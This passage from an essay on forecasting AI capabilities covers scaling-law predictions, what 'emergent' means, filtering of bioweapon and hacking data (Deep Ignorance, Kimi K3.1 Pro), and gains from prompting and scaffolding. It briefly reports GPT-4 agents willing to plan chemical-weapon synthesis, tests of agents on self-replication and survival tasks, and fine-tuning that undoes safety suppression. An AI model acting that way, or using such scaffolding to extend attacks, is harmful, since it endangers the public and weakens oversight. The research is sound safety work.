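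OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. For the third-easiest group, it predicted GPT-4's performance very accurately from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

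The 15 missing problems matter more than that one miss. OpenAI needed every small model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts to estimate a pass rate. The method therefore predicts how a weak ability will grow, but gives no forecast for problems that small models never solve. A safety team would most want a warning about abilities that small models don't show at all.

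OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, but people usually quote the average pass rate, which can differ even when the average logarithm is the same. If a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 10%. If it solves one of them 1% of the time and the other always, the average logarithm is the same, but the average pass rate is about 50%. To predict the usual score, a forecaster therefore also has to know how success will be spread across the problems.

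OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies a version of the HumanEval formula to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and gives the model k attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. With a larger k, rare successes show up in the scores of small models, and the paper treats k as a setting that testers can adjust to make scores more predictable. It also reports a tighter fit when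 it separates compute into the number of parameters and the amount of training text. That result is for models within the range used for fitting, whose scores are easier to predict than those of larger models.

Scores on multiple-choice exams are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose that a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, it picks the right one. If they get 45%, 15% and 10%, it doesn't. So a forecaster must predict how the model will spread probability across the wrong options, as well as how much it will give to the right one.

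### Predicting a jump from models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model performs at chance. They found that the rise began in weaker models when they fine-tuned the models on a task than when they only gave them a few examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began in even weaker models.

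This gives a forecaster something to measure. The method goes like this:

1. Fine-tune small models on different amounts of data for the task.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which performance begins to climb.
3. Fit a curve to how that point moves as the amount of data shrinks.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They describe performance as flat until loss L falls below some value E, and as a straight climb after that:

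performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score during the flat stage, and A is the steepness of the climb. E is then modeled as a function of D, the number of fine-tuning examples: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. The constants are estimated from the data.

For the main test, they fitted the curve on snapshots saved while training a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the start of the rise was within 0.1 of the actual loss, which met their standard for success. They then removed the stronger snapshots to see how early the forecast would have worked.

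| Benchmark | What it tests | How much more compute the first model past the threshold had used |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These are counterexamples to the idea that a sharp rise can't be foreseen. Snell and colleagues also found that the rises on MMLU and CommonsenseQA persisted when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for them.

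The method works only up to about four times the compute, though, so it can't forecast a developer's next model if that model will use ten times the compute of the last one. Snell and colleagues say their results fall "far short" of the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. The GSM8K figure also counts the earliest successful forecast, although a later one, made with more data, narrowly failed.

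This test was also done in hindsight. The larger models already existed, and the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, which may make the version they preferred look more accurate than it is. Snell and colleagues did make one real forecast, about a difficult programming benchmark called APPS. All the LLaMA 2 models, up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of its problems. The researchers predicted that the rise would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept training on the same data. They had no such model to check the forecast against.

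In that forecast, going from 70 to 325 billion parameters on LLaMA 2's curve lowers the loss by only about 0.15. At that end of the curve, even if a forecast meets the 0.1 standard, the model could be several times larger or smaller than expected.

Fine-tuning also requires somebody to choose the task in advance and collect examples of people doing it well. That is easy for school mathematics, but for a dangerous ability such as pathogen design, it means assembling a hazardous dataset and training models on it. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

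### Forecasting from loss and from related skills

Snell and colleagues plotted ability against loss because models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss. They cite several earlier groups who also found loss highly predictive of benchmark results. A forecaster can therefore predict loss from compute, then benchmark score from loss. The first prediction is usually good, but the second requires some models that have already started to improve on the benchmark.

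The second prediction also depends on models being alike. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme counterexample of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to every Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but changes in training data or in how a developer splits text into tokens can also shift loss without changing what a model can do.

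Another approach predicts a capability from a model's other abilities. Models that do well at programming tend to do well at mathematics and science too, so a small number of shared factors may account for much of the difference between models. An outsider could estimate those factors from easy tests and use them to predict results on a harder one. Snell and colleagues describe work by Ruan and colleagues that uses such correlations across many model families. A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to train a series of models for it.

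Forecasting one ability from others works only while they keep improving together. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines four measures of capability. Three of them sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, continued on its earlier linear trend. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers hadn't concentrated on in recent training. A forecaster who relied on the other three measures would have overestimated progress on the fourth, and the same method could underestimate progress on a dangerous skill.

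Chance also limits how well developers can forecast a capability. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same setup don't produce the same model. Suppose that 10% of models at one size learn a certain ability, and 90% do at ten times that size. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see the ability appear suddenly, even if the probability of learning it rises gradually between the two sizes. The best possible forecast would be a probability. A laboratory can repeat a small run twenty times to estimate that probability, but repeating its largest run would hardly be worth the money.

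It is unclear how much this matters for real dangers. OpenAI noted that performance on a single HumanEval problem can get worse with scale, and it got its good predictions by averaging over many problems. Snell and colleagues attributed their odd failure on GSM8K to noise. Broad scores average out such irregularities, but a measure of a single dangerous skill might not.

### When the trend itself changes

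All these methods assume that developers will train the next model much as they trained earlier ones. Reasoning models broke that assumption in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, then started to rise about twice as fast. Loss hardly reflected the change. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

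Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026, but the ECI and another capability index show no matching break. METR proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, roughly the room they have to write out their reasoning.

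METR's graph doesn't show whether the scaling law failed, because it plots loss against release date, and a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If compute had grown by the same factor every year, OpenAI's formula would predict a smaller drop in loss each year. The steeper fall must therefore have some other cause, such as a burst of spending, better training methods or a measurement error.

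gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for a fairly mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had been waiting. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, OpenAI's staff could have expected the change while outsiders were surprised by it.

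The shape of the graph may be partly a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one, and that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a new way of splitting text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, so an equally good model gets a higher loss. That would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more abrupt. thezvi doubts that an artefact explains the graph's shape.

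Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress loss leaves out. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a forecaster watching only loss would miss about half of the progress.

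A break in one company's trend can still help people predict a break in another's. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, with a speed-up about as large as OpenAI's in 2024, possibly because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. Someone who understood the first break might have expected the second, though perhaps not its date.

### The premise that the argument needs

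Some capabilities that rise sharply can be predicted, so the premise linking "sharp" to "unforeseeable" is false as a general rule. The ten-step example shows that a sharp curve doesn't by itself make a rise unpredictable, and Snell and colleagues predicted four real rises from models that were still performing near chance.

There is good support for the narrower premise that a company shouldn't promise to foresee every dangerous ability of its next model. When every existing model fails at a task, forecasters have only short-range methods, which researchers have tested on a few ordinary benchmarks but not on dangerous skills. These methods also require someone to choose the task, and they can fail if the developer changes its training recipe. The evidence doesn't show that trying to forecast is pointless, and a few small experiments could give useful warning of a danger that people have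 already identified.

### Scores, dates and harm

The successes so far are mostly predictions of scores. OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would perform given its compute, and Snell and colleagues predicted the loss at which a rise would begin. Neither predicted a date, which would also require knowing when a company will train the larger model and whether better methods will reach the same loss sooner.

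The most popular tool for forecasting dates is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. For years it doubled about every seven months. By 2026, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the doubling time had fallen to about three and a half months. Going from one-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks takes between six and seven doublings, which is nearly four years at the old rate and less than two at the new one.

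ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the faster rate, that is about four months of progress, which is an acceptable error for a long-range forecast.

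Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could raise its time horizon through most of the 2-to-30-minute range, which would look like a large jump. Anyone who took that jump as the normal pace would forecast the next one too early.

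METR publishes its own forecasts with suitable labels. Its page of rough research updates, *Notes*, includes a simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026 that predicts 99% automation of AI research by around 2032. Since then the loss trend has changed, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A forecast that far ahead depends on trends that may change within the year.

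Harm is even harder to predict, because even a correctly predicted score may be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. METR found that repository maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' software fixes that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A forecaster could have predicted the benchmark score exactly and still overestimated the agents' usefulness. But an attacker may not care whether code meets a maintainer's standards, so a forecaster relying on the same score could also underestimate a danger. To forecast damage to a hospital, for example, the forecaster would have to know who will use the model, how often they can retry, and whether the hospital has installed its security updates.

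## What "not trained for" means, and which meaning matters for risk

The alarming argument also shifts from abilities that rise sharply to abilities that nobody trained for. "Not trained for" is ambiguous too, and Rogers and Luccioni split it into two definitions:

- **Definition 3.5:** a property is emergent if the model saw no training data for it.
- **Definition 3.6:** a property is emergent if the developers didn't know that they were training the model for it, even if they were.

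Definition 3.5 is about the data, and Definition 3.6 is about what the developers know. In the earlier chess example, ChatGPT's ability fails Definition 3.5 because of the transcripts on the web, but it could still meet Definition 3.6 if nobody at OpenAI realised that they were in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni joke that, under Definition 3.6, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

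Definition 3.6 is close to "untargeted", but not the same. A developer might know that its data includes millions of chess games and have no interest in chess. The model's chess ability would then be untargeted, but it wouldn't meet Definition 3.6. The definition also differs from "unforeseen", because a developer who has never looked at the data could still guess that a model trained on the web will pick up some chess.

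### Has any ability appeared without a training signal?

Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability meets Definition 3.5. Part of the problem is that some training data is secret, but even when the data is public, they say, researchers lack a method for working out how much evidence in the training text, and of what kind, contributed to a particular output.

Testing a model on freshly written questions doesn't solve this, because a new question can closely resemble an old one. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. Those sets are tiny compared with a language model's training data. A question can also reach a developer without appearing on the web. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what researchers typed into its paid service,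 so a question tried on one model may have ended up in the next model's training data.

They also point to signs that models rely on material seen in training. In one study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, as we'd expect if the older questions had leaked into the training data.

But without a method for connecting outputs to their sources, nobody can show that every ability had a source either. Rogers and Luccioni start from the better assumption, since these models are known to gain abilities by learning from data, but they haven't proved that this explains every case.

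Definition 3.5 is also vague about what counts as data "for" a property. A model that correctly adds 412 and 359 may never have seen that sum, though it has seen thousands of others. If only that exact sum counts, models do things without training data all the time, but if any arithmetic counts, this model had plenty. Havlík writes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that abilities often seem to appear "unexpectedly without explicit training". One of his examples is a model that recognises cats in pictures it has never seen. That is impressive generalisation, but the model learned the pattern from other pictures of cats.

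### Skills that combine

Learning to fix software bugs can also teach someone how to exploit them. To fix a bug, a programmer reads the code, works out which input triggers the fault, and writes a short program that reproduces it. An attacker does the same, then uses the fault to run their own commands.

A developer could reward a model only for writing and repairing software and end up with a model that can break into it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in roughly this way. Nobody would have aimed for the ability, and a search of the training data for documents about hacking might find very little. But the data and rewards would have taught most of the skills that make up hacking, so the ability would have had some training signal.

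Neither of Rogers and Luccioni's definitions describes this case well. Under Definition 3.5, the answer depends on whether bug-fixing counts as training data for hacking. Under Definition 3.6, the developers might know every document in the dataset and still not realise what the model could do by combining the skills it learned from them.

### Which meaning matters depends on the purpose

A developer has reason to warn and test whenever it doesn't know what its model can do. A company that is unsure whether its model could help someone make a pathogen should test it, wherever the model's knowledge came from. Knowing the training data still helps testers decide where to look first. If the data includes thousands of virology papers, they should start with virology.

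Preventing an ability by filtering the data is more demanding. There has to be a training signal for the ability, and the developer has to find and remove that signal without losing too much that it wants to keep. If an ability had no training signal, filtering couldn't prevent it.

Liability depends on what the developer could have known. In negligence cases, courts generally consider what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by never looking at its data. The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images avoids this problem by covering "reasonably foreseeable" outcomes.

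Combined skills are harder for a court to judge. The first company whose coding model turned out to be good at hacking might plausibly say that nobody could have expected it, but a company can't plausibly say that after several well-publicised cases.

### Removing dangerous biology from the data

The most direct way to find out whether some material taught an ability is to train a model without that material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full dataset for one model and filtered versions for the others.

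The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The researchers had used a language model to compile the list from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Documents with fewer than two of these words stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and judged which were really about the dangerous topics.

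In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, with 1,076 questions, they presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

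On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their results in subjects outside biology did not decline overall. All the models had the same design and the same amount of training, so this is good evidence that the unfiltered model got its knowledge from the removed documents. Rogers and Luccioni had complained that such evidence was missing. This experiment provides it, though for a whole topic rather than a single output.

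O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was absent or just hidden. Many safety methods train a finished model to suppress knowledge, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo them. One of these methods, called circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The filtered models also largely resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject itself, which ran for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

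That is much better than earlier methods, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. The researchers think good data might be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, and the filtered models did well when shown a passage containing each answer. Because the models could still understand text about biology, an AI agent with a search engine could look up facts it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model would add little. This is a good reply when the answer is a single fact on a web page, but it is less convincing when the user needs help to understand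 twenty technical papers.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. In two other studies, researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special facts. They tested models from one of those studies and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones. Their evidence about knowledge comes from small models answering factual questions, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

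### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

By 2025, several large developers had said that they filtered harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison for hacking in a far larger model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily rather than sharply as post-training increased. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the data for "mid-training", the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for succeeding.

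Moonshot removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It planned to let anyone download the model, and said it did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to reconcile with the security tasks. A company that rewards a model for security work is aiming at security skill, even if it wants that skill for defence. At most, the model's usefulness to attackers was untargeted.

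Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts at each task. It succeeds if it can make the program run any code the model chooses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores in the middle column below. The last column converts them into a success rate per attempt, assuming for simplicity that all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent.

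| Model | Tasks solved | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 54% |

With the security material, the score rose by 57.2 points over K3. Most of the improvement remained by either measure when the material was removed. Removing it took away 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain, or more than a quarter of the gain measured per attempt.

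The released model must have got its remaining ability from something that Moonshot kept. General coding skill is an obvious candidate. If hacking is largely a combination of ordinary programming skills, we'd expect only a partial fall, because removing the security training would take away some specialist tricks and leave the rest.

But two other explanations fit. The filter may have missed relevant material, or K3.1 Pro may have inherited security knowledge from K3. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and the reported cuts were to later stages of training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 scored 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June.

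K3 is some evidence against the idea that a model good at programming will automatically be good at hacking, because its general benchmark results were strong but its exploit scores were weak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, K3's training was an accidental version of the same experiment, and general programming skill was not enough to make it excellent at hacking.

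K3.1 Pro then did far better at hacking after a modest gain in programming, from K3's 55.95% to 61.2% on Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding projects. Combined skills could still explain the jump in hacking, since raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% in the earlier ten-step example tripled the chance of completing an attack. The figures would also fit a filter that let a lot of security material through.

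To help separate these explanations, Moonshot could train one version with security material removed from pretraining as well, and another with an equal amount of ordinary code removed. If removing the ordinary code lowered the hacking score about as much as removing the security material, that would support the idea of combined skills.

The biology filter worked much better than the hacking filter. This may be because developers can filter out facts but not skills, but the experiments also differed in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, while Moonshot started with a trained model. Moonshot's K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models O'Brien and colleagues used.

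Moonshot's filter still helped, doubling the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But it could do little to keep hacking tools from criminals, because the model that Moonshot planned to make downloadable solves 81% of the tasks, and Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solves 85.7%.

### Tracing an ability to its sources

Both experiments removed a whole topic. A developer might also want to know which particular documents a model learned an ability from. The simplest method is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. A match shows that the text was there, but not that the model relied on it. A failed search is even weaker evidence, because the source may be worded differently.

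A better measure compares two training runs, where D is a document or a group of documents:

contribution of D = score with all the data − score without D

This would require a new training run for every D, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how a particular output would change if one document had counted slightly more or less during training. For models with billions of parameters, the calculation depends on rough approximations, and it is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a large body of text.

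Even an exact measure of what each piece of training data contributed can mislead. If two web pages state the same fact and either is enough to teach it, removing one changes nothing, so each has a contribution of zero, although together they taught the model the fact. The opposite problem arises when an ability combines several skills. If an attack requires both knowledge of computer memory and practice at debugging, removing the material for either one destroys the ability, so each seems responsible for all of it.

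These methods can therefore give good evidence that a training signal existed, but they can hardly prove that there was none. If an ability remains after a developer removes every document suspected of teaching it, other documents may have taught it, alone or in combination.

### Does "unforeseen" ever imply "without training signal"?

An unforeseen capability isn't necessarily an untrained one, because people can fail to predict what is in their own data. A company that never looked at its chess transcripts might be surprised when its model plays chess. An untrained ability can also be foreseen, as when farmers expect a newborn foal to stand even though nobody teaches it to.

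Surprise could be weak evidence of a missing signal if the surprised people knew the data thoroughly and had thought hard about what a model would learn from it. But developers train on far more text than anyone could read, so they would often be surprised even if every ability had an ordinary source. There is therefore no good evidence for the second bridging premise, that nothing in the data or rewards trained the abilities that rise sharply.

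A better premise for the pessimistic conclusion about controlling training is that a dangerous ability may get plenty of training signal from material the developer wants to keep. Even if Moonshot removed lessons about security, it could hardly remove programming from a model it sells to programmers.

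## Capability gains after release from prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning

A finished model can surprise people even if its abilities grew smoothly with scale and all came from ordinary training data, because users think of better prompts, connect the model to new tools, or train it a little further. A test result therefore depends on both the model and the testers' skill at *elicitation*, or getting a finished model to show what it can do.

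Anderljung and colleagues listed five techniques that, by 2023, had already made released models more capable: fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting, outside tools, automated searches for better prompts, and larger programs built around a model. Users also find weaknesses after release. Years after GPT-3 came out, somebody discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

### What each technique changes

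Step-by-step prompting changes only the text given to the model. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so if it has to answer a long word problem immediately, it must do all the calculation within the first token or two. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. A user can get this effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question or by including a few worked solutions.

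People can also use a language model to find a good prompt. They show it some inputs and outputs, ask what instruction could have produced them, and keep whichever suggestion works best.

OpenAI now extends the step-by-step idea by training its models to reason privately, and at greater length, before they reply. A tester can choose how much reasoning the model does, so the same model can get different scores depending on how much the tester is willing to spend.

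A model can use tools for work it does badly on its own. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. It beat GPT-3, which is 26 times as large, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. It didn't get much better at translation, even with the translator.

Some tools let a model do things that it couldn't do by writing text alone. In one experiment, researchers connected GPT-4 to the web, hardware manuals and laboratory robots, and the system made several chemicals. Anderljung and colleagues cite the same researchers' finding that the model was sometimes willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

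Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Reflexion, for example, prompts GPT-4 with the result of its last action to explain how it could have done better, then adds the answer to the next prompt.

A simple scaffold could greatly raise the agent's success rate in the earlier hospital example. Without it, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes the break-in 11% of the time. Suppose the scaffold detects each failed step and lets the agent retry it once. If the second try is independent of the first, the success rate per step rises to 96%, and the agent completes all ten steps 66% of the time with no change to the model. The retries add at most two steps on average.

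An attacker without this scaffold could start again from the beginning after every failure. Ten independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, give a 68% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a network will often misunderstand it again. Repetition also helps only if somebody can recognise a success. An attacker can easily tell when they have broken into a network, but a mathematics problem may require a second model, called a verifier, to pick the most promising answer.

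Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking it produces a new model, but it usually takes very little compute. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 6,209 human demonstrations to teach it to use a web browser, which took about 0.01% of the compute of the original training.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ability or taught a new one. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that although a few examples can change a model substantially, better data could have a far larger effect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models largely resisted fine-tuning on the missing biology, which suggests that a little fine-tuning works best when earlier training has already supplied the knowledge.

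### Measuring the gain in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a translation test aren't necessarily equal improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. They asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to train a model that did equally well without the technique. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

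CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to match its improved performance by training alone. A gain of 5 means the technique improved performance on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Two of Google's PaLM models illustrate the gain from step-by-step prompting. They have 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and Google trained both on the same 780 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, step-by-step prompting raised the smaller model's score more than switching to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from prompting is therefore at least 540/62, or about 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

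That figure could still be too high. The definition assumes that developers train each model as efficiently as possible, and training a model nearly nine times as large efficiently would normally take more text. A better-trained model might have matched the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with less compute.

Here are some of their other estimates, all for models from 2023 or earlier.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
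|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two other benchmarks | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
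| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tasks | 0.31% | Same |

Most of the techniques improved performance on some benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. These numbers don't measure general ability, as the last row shows. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions made it much better at following instructions, but not nearly as good overall as a model trained with 3,900 times the compute.

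Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They often had to compare models from different families. Toolformer's gain, for instance, comes from comparing it with GPT-3, but Toolformer is a modified version of GPT-J, another organisation's model, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with tools. They also found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in newer models.

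The measure doesn't work when a technique lets a model do a new kind of task. A bare language model can't operate a laboratory robot however much compute is used to train it, so there is no C′ to estimate. It is also unclear how far the gains add up when people combine techniques.

Scaffolding sometimes achieves very little. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 study that tested four agents on tasks related to copying themselves and surviving without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none could do harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

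### The same models on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A player must explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many more or fewer actions the player needs than people do. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes its moves to the game.

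In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" and linked it to a type of intelligence that AI struggles with. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved long-open mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's low score to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used *compaction*, which summarises a long history. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

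*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a later model's results on non-public games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now uses two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same comparison for two newer models.

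| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but with adapters the difference is 2.5 points. A government comparing the models' ability on unfamiliar tasks would get a very different impression depending on which setup it looked at.

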